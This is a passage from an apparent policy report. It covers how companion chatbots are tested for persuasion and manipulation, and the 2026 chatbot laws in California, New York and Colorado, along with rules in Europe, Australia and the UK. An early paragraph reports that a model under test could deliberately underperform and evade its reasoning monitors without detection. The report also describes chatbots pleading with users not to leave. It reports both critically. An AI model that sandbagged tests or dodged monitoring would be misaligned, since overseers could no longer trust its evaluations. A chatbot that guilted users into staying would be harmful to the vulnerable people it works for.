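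Tests could also miss a danger, because someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may trust it far more than a stranger would after nine minutes. The chatbot may remember that person's divorce, debt or fear of being alone.

Results also vary by topic and country, so a test of a chatbot's persuasiveness about food supplements in Britain is weak evidence of how persuasive it would be about loans in India. King reports that Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. The company also plans to study sound, images and video.

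The company that builds a model often leaves the chatbot's instructions to an operator, who can tell the same model to be a patient tutor or a jealous girlfriend. The developer can't test every set of instructions, so each operator needs to audit its own product, including any memory of past conversations. Safeguards in the product may also make it safer than the model alone. OpenAI, for example, runs its main tests of harmful requests without the extra protections that users get.

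Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning before answering, and OpenAI searches that reasoning for signs that the model is considering how it will be graded or monitored. The search can't detect anything the model leaves out of its written reasoning. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly without being detected. OpenAI acknowledges that not observing failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings. These tests weren't about persuasion, but a model that recognised a persuasion audit might use fewer manipulative techniques in it than with a real customer.

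### Trials inside the product

An operator could avoid many of these problems by running a randomised trial among its own users:

| Problem with laboratory tests | What a trial in the product could do |
|---|---|
| Participants are paid to pay attention | Fix it, because people use the chatbot as they normally would |
| One session isn't months of use | Fix it if the trial runs for months |
| Results differ by topic and country | Measure the effect wherever the product has enough users |
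| Memory and instructions change behaviour | Fix it for that product only |
| The model may recognise a test | Reduce the problem, because the conversations are real |

The easiest trial to justify is one in which nobody faces more persuasion than usual. Suppose a companion app's characters plead with users who try to leave. The operator could retrain the model to say goodbye politely, give the new version to a random half of its adult users, and compare how long the two groups stay and how much money they spend. A month later, it could ask both groups whether they were happy with the time they had spent on the app.

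With a million users in each group, the operator could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in an outcome it records for everyone, such as whether a user pays for a subscription. If only 5% of users answered a survey, the smallest difference it could reliably detect in their answers would be about 0.9 points, and the people who replied might not be typical.

A clear notice and an easy opt-out may be enough for this kind of trial, since the other half of users keep the product they already have. But the operator suspects that this product is harming them, so the operator should end the trial as soon as the answer is clear.

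A trial that adds persuasion needs much stronger consent. A line in the terms of service isn't enough. People should explicitly agree that the chatbot may try to change their minds over the next few weeks, even if they don't learn the subject until the end. They should be able to leave at any time, and an ethics board that the operator doesn't control should approve the plan. Akbulut and colleagues offer a good model for debriefing participants, who watched a video about the experiment, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they understood it.

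Children and people in crisis shouldn't take part in a persuasion trial, but an operator's ordinary checks miss some of them. The operator should therefore ask volunteers for stronger proof of age than it asks of other users, and remove anyone who shows signs of crisis during the trial.

Asking for consent could distort the results if it puts people on their guard. This effect may be modest, since in the experiment with sponsored books, only slightly fewer people chose a sponsored book when they saw a warning and labels. Volunteers may also differ from people who decline. Testing whether a chatbot can recruit terrorists would be unacceptable even with consent.

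Testing a model on users requires releasing it to some of them. The operator could start with 1% of users and decide in advance what result would stop the release, such as a given rise in the share who regret a purchase. Setting that threshold early would make it harder to explain away a bad result when the rest of the launch is already scheduled.

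## What does the law require, and who checks the operator?

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework. In 2026, several American states made some safeguards legally required, mostly to protect users under 18. California's law is among the most detailed, and it provides for outside audits.

### Adam's Law

California already regulated companion chatbots under SB 243, a 2025 law that requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to publish their procedure for doing so. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed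 a ballot measure together, but halted it after child-safety groups and others criticised it. Legislators built on the measure's framework, so OpenAI, one of the companies that the new law regulates, helped to design the law's starting point.

Newsom signed that law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The text seems to leave California without chatbot rules specific to minors for six months, although the suicide procedure for all users stays in force.

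The law probably covers some general chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that it defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not how the company sells it. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For chatbots in apps, the operator relies mainly on an age signal from the operating system. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires the operating system to ask for an age when someone sets up an account and to pass on one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The operator must request the signal and is then legally presumed to know the user's bracket.

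If the signal can't establish someone's age, for instance because they use a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft accepts age estimates based on a person's face, government documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of their age.

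A chatbot's app and website could therefore treat the same child differently. The operating system has to ask for an age but doesn't have to verify it, so a 14-year-old whose tablet was set up with an adult's birth date would count as an adult in the app. On the website, a false birth date wouldn't be enough to pass as an adult.

An operator that bans children has far fewer duties. It must still check ages and publish how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess risks to children or undergo an audit. This gives companies a reason to ban children. It also means no auditor has to examine the age check at a company like Character.AI, even though the ban depends entirely on it.

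### What an admitted child gets

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must consider physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. If it uses only public tests, it must explain why it didn't run any others. This rule is sensible because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test such as VERA-MH.

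By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. A child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The memory rule doesn't cover information needed to keep the child safe, so it probably allows notes like OpenAI's "safety summaries".

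The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from:

- praising or flattering a child out of proportion to the context
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- expressing romantic interest or claiming to have feelings
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

These rules would cover many of the clingy replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But they protect only children, and "reasonable measures" don't have to work every time. An operator that trained its model against flattery and monitored the results might comply even if the model still flattered some teenagers.

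### When a child is in danger

Adam's Law requires an operator to refer children in crisis to a hotline or similar service. A stronger duty applies once the operator concludes that a child is in "credible and imminent" danger of self-harm or suicide. It must then take at least one of two further steps. It can alert a linked parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so, unless the alert risks serious harm to the child. Or it can give the child a direct connection to the 988 line or an equivalent.

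A button that calls 988 is therefore enough at this stage, even if the parent's account is linked. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The June 2026 draft was stricter, requiring operators to notify linked parents within 12 hours by default if there was a substantial risk of serious harm of any kind the law covers. Leaving operators a choice is defensible while there is so little evidence on whether alerts help.

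But the stronger duty begins only when the operator decides that the threat is credible and imminent. If its software misses a suicidal child, the operator never makes that decision and doesn't have to alert anyone. The law doesn't set a maximum share of missed cases or require a human reviewer. The duty also covers only danger to the child, so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

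### What the auditor examines

For a chatbot already on the market, the operator must complete its first independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029. A chatbot released after that date needs an audit before launch. The operator must repeat the audit every two years, and before any major change that, by its own assessment, raises the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exempts most small companion apps, including those that try to attract users bigger platforms have turned away.

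Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and only one can take effect. Which one depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, became law in time. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September 2026. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, which meets the deadline, so the version written to work with AB 1405 applies. The other version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, a requirement that some summaries of Adam's Law still mention.

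AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their independence. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, evaluate systems they helped to build, or seek a job with the company during the audit. They must report what they couldn't examine. From 2029, auditors must register before they carry out such an audit. An operator that completes its first audit in 2028 could still use an unregistered auditor, and these rules might not apply to that auditor. In that case, Adam's Law would require only that the auditor be an independent third party.

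The audit examines the policies, procedures and systems the operator uses to comply with the law. The auditor reports whether the operator has established these controls and follows them, and could do so without testing whether the safety measures work. The report also describes any such tests.

The audit section doesn't require anyone to measure how often a chatbot tries to persuade children, or how much it changes what they believe and do. An operator might pass by showing the auditor a policy against emotional reliance, records of staff training and a set of test conversations, even if nobody had checked whether teenagers became more dependent after a month of use. The separate risk assessment might not cover this either, because psychological harm counts only if it is severe. The law does require tests with children and parents every two years, but these only check whether families can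 find and use the safety features.

The public won't see the full audit report. The operator must publish a high-level summary within 90 days and send the attorney general a more detailed one. The attorney general can demand the report itself "for cause", but the operator may redact trade secrets and private information, and the report stays confidential. The June draft would have sent every report to the attorney general and given qualified researchers access to anonymised data. Without that access, outsiders will find it hard to judge how demanding the audits are.

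StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California also passed SB 813, a framework for organisations that verify whether AI systems meet certain standards. It adds that Illinois now requires annual outside audits of major frontier developers.

### Fines and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If one negligent violation affected 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

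Families can also sue if a violation of the rules on crisis response, default settings or chatbot behaviour harms a child, but not just because an operator skipped an audit. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that this is the only new California bill it reviewed that gives private individuals a new right to sue. Lawsuits may check operators more thoroughly than audits do, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents, but families usually sue after the harm has happened.

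### New York's twelve banned features

New York's law bans particular kinds of chatbot behaviour and doesn't require an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any general chatbot and lists twelve "unsafe" features, including claiming to have human emotions, expressing personal opinions, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy and producing sexually explicit material.

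| | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Flattery of children | Reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery | Banned |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off by default, with an exception for safety | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Outside audit | Yes, for large operators that admit children | No |
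| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| New right for families to sue | Yes, for actual harm | No |

An operator must keep the unsafe features switched off for a user until it has determined by an acceptable method that the user isn't a minor. A typed birth date counts only if it indicates that the user is a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep it. Persona's seven-day limit for deleting images from ChatGPT's age appeals may therefore be too long in New York.

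The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected to an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools and that its rules on age contradicted one another. The enacted law still defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but not knowing a user's age doesn't excuse an operator that hasn't checked it.

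Two of the bans could make crisis detection worse. One prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. If a teenager hints at suicide, the chatbot should ask about it, and a court would probably accept the question as a direct response. It's less clear that a court would do so if the teenager had only asked how to find a new home for a dog.

The other ban is on using a minor's mental-health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. Unlike California, New York makes no exception for safety, so if a child's chat on Monday showed that they were suicidal, the chatbot might not be allowed to use that information on Tuesday. An operator could argue that the ban doesn't cover a separate crisis classifier because it isn't part of the chatbot, but the state should add an explicit safety exception.

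New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of illegally obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. For a large developer, losing a model could be much worse than a fine. The attorney general must also run a website for complaints, so enforcement may depend heavily on parents and outside testers who notice problems.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the law's breadth is a strength. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several categories are vague or undefined. For example, it isn't clear whether a chatbot may tell a 12-year-old that her essay is excellent. California's limit on disproportionate praise is easier to defend, although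 it also requires judgement.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, applies from 1 January 2027 to services open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation. Operators must use "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. This is less demanding than California's law, which requires operators to determine users' ages or protect everyone, but Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states.

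Colorado makes operators report to the attorney general every year. In August 2026, the attorney general's office proposed rules, including some on what the report should contain, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). However, in a July budget analysis, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) predicted that the law would require no extra state spending or staff in its first two budget years. Unless the attorney general moves people from other work, the office may have little time to check the reports.

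Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The count includes New York's earlier chatbot law but predates S9051B.

All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to help. Some extend the crisis procedure to eating disorders or threats of violence. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a further step for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. This addresses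 the problem of repeating a number the user has already ignored, but it may not involve another person, because the further step can come from the AI.

Most of the laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This gives operators a reason not to check ages carefully. Connecticut instead bans offering minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That rule could discourage testing, since an audit that finds manipulation also gives a prosecutor evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the tests.

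### Europe, Australia and the UK

The EU regulates manipulation more directly than the American states do, and protects adults too. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

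A randomised experiment could provide good evidence that a chatbot changes people's decisions, but the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Persuading someone to choose a sponsored $7 book almost certainly wouldn't meet that requirement, though a companion chatbot that manipulated a lonely man into spending his savings probably would.

Article 5 doesn't require companies to run such experiments. The closest thing to a duty to test for manipulation is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. For the most powerful models, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must evaluate each model, decide in advance how much risk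 is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. They also generally have to let independent evaluators test the model.

The code mainly addresses influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that makes one user dependent falls outside its main focus. It also binds the model's developer, not a small company that builds a companion app on the model. The code generally calls for measurable risk tiers, and OpenAI's governance framework has none for manipulation.

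Australia's rules concentrate on harmful content. Industry codes that came into force in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with age checks where the risk is high. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Before the codes applied, it used its legal powers to make four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, explain how they protected children. Companies may reveal more when they have to answer specific questions than when they choose what to publish.

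The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with one another or publish pornography. Those that publish pornography must use highly effective age checks. But the Act wasn't written for chatbots, so one that only talks privately with one user could fall outside it. In February 2026, the government promised to close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Much emotional manipulation isn't illegal content, so that change alone wouldn't stop a chatbot from pleading with a user not to leave.

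### Challenges in court and bills in Congress

Most of the new state laws haven't taken effect, so courts have had little chance to rule on them. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, often sues over laws on children's internet use. Its suit against California's 2022 law on the design of online services for children led a federal judge to block the law, which California replaced in September 2026. NetChoice also commented on Colorado's proposed rules, asking the state to exclude coding assistants, productivity tools and other products unlike companion chatbots.

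NetChoice also challenged the age checks in California's 2024 social media law. Adam's Law relies on those checks for users without a device signal. In 2025, a federal appeals court found that part of the case premature because the attorney general hadn't finished the rules. Once the rules are finished, NetChoice could try again, and a win might also weaken the age duty for chatbots.

New York's law looks more vulnerable to a court challenge than California's. Judges can strike down a law too vague for companies to know what it bans, and a ban on expressing opinions restricts speech because of its content. The Supreme Court's *Paxton* ruling gives states limited help because it concerned pornography. States may reply that a chatbot's words aren't protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI,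 but that decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states against regulating it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he told officials to exempt child-safety rules from their proposal for a federal law overriding state ones, so state chatbot laws for minors may be more likely to survive than other state AI laws.

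Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, but it has not become law. As introduced, it would make operators verify every user's age, ban minors from companion chatbots, and create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conduct. It would impose the strictest kind of age gate nationwide, but it wouldn't require anyone to measure how persuasive a chatbot is.
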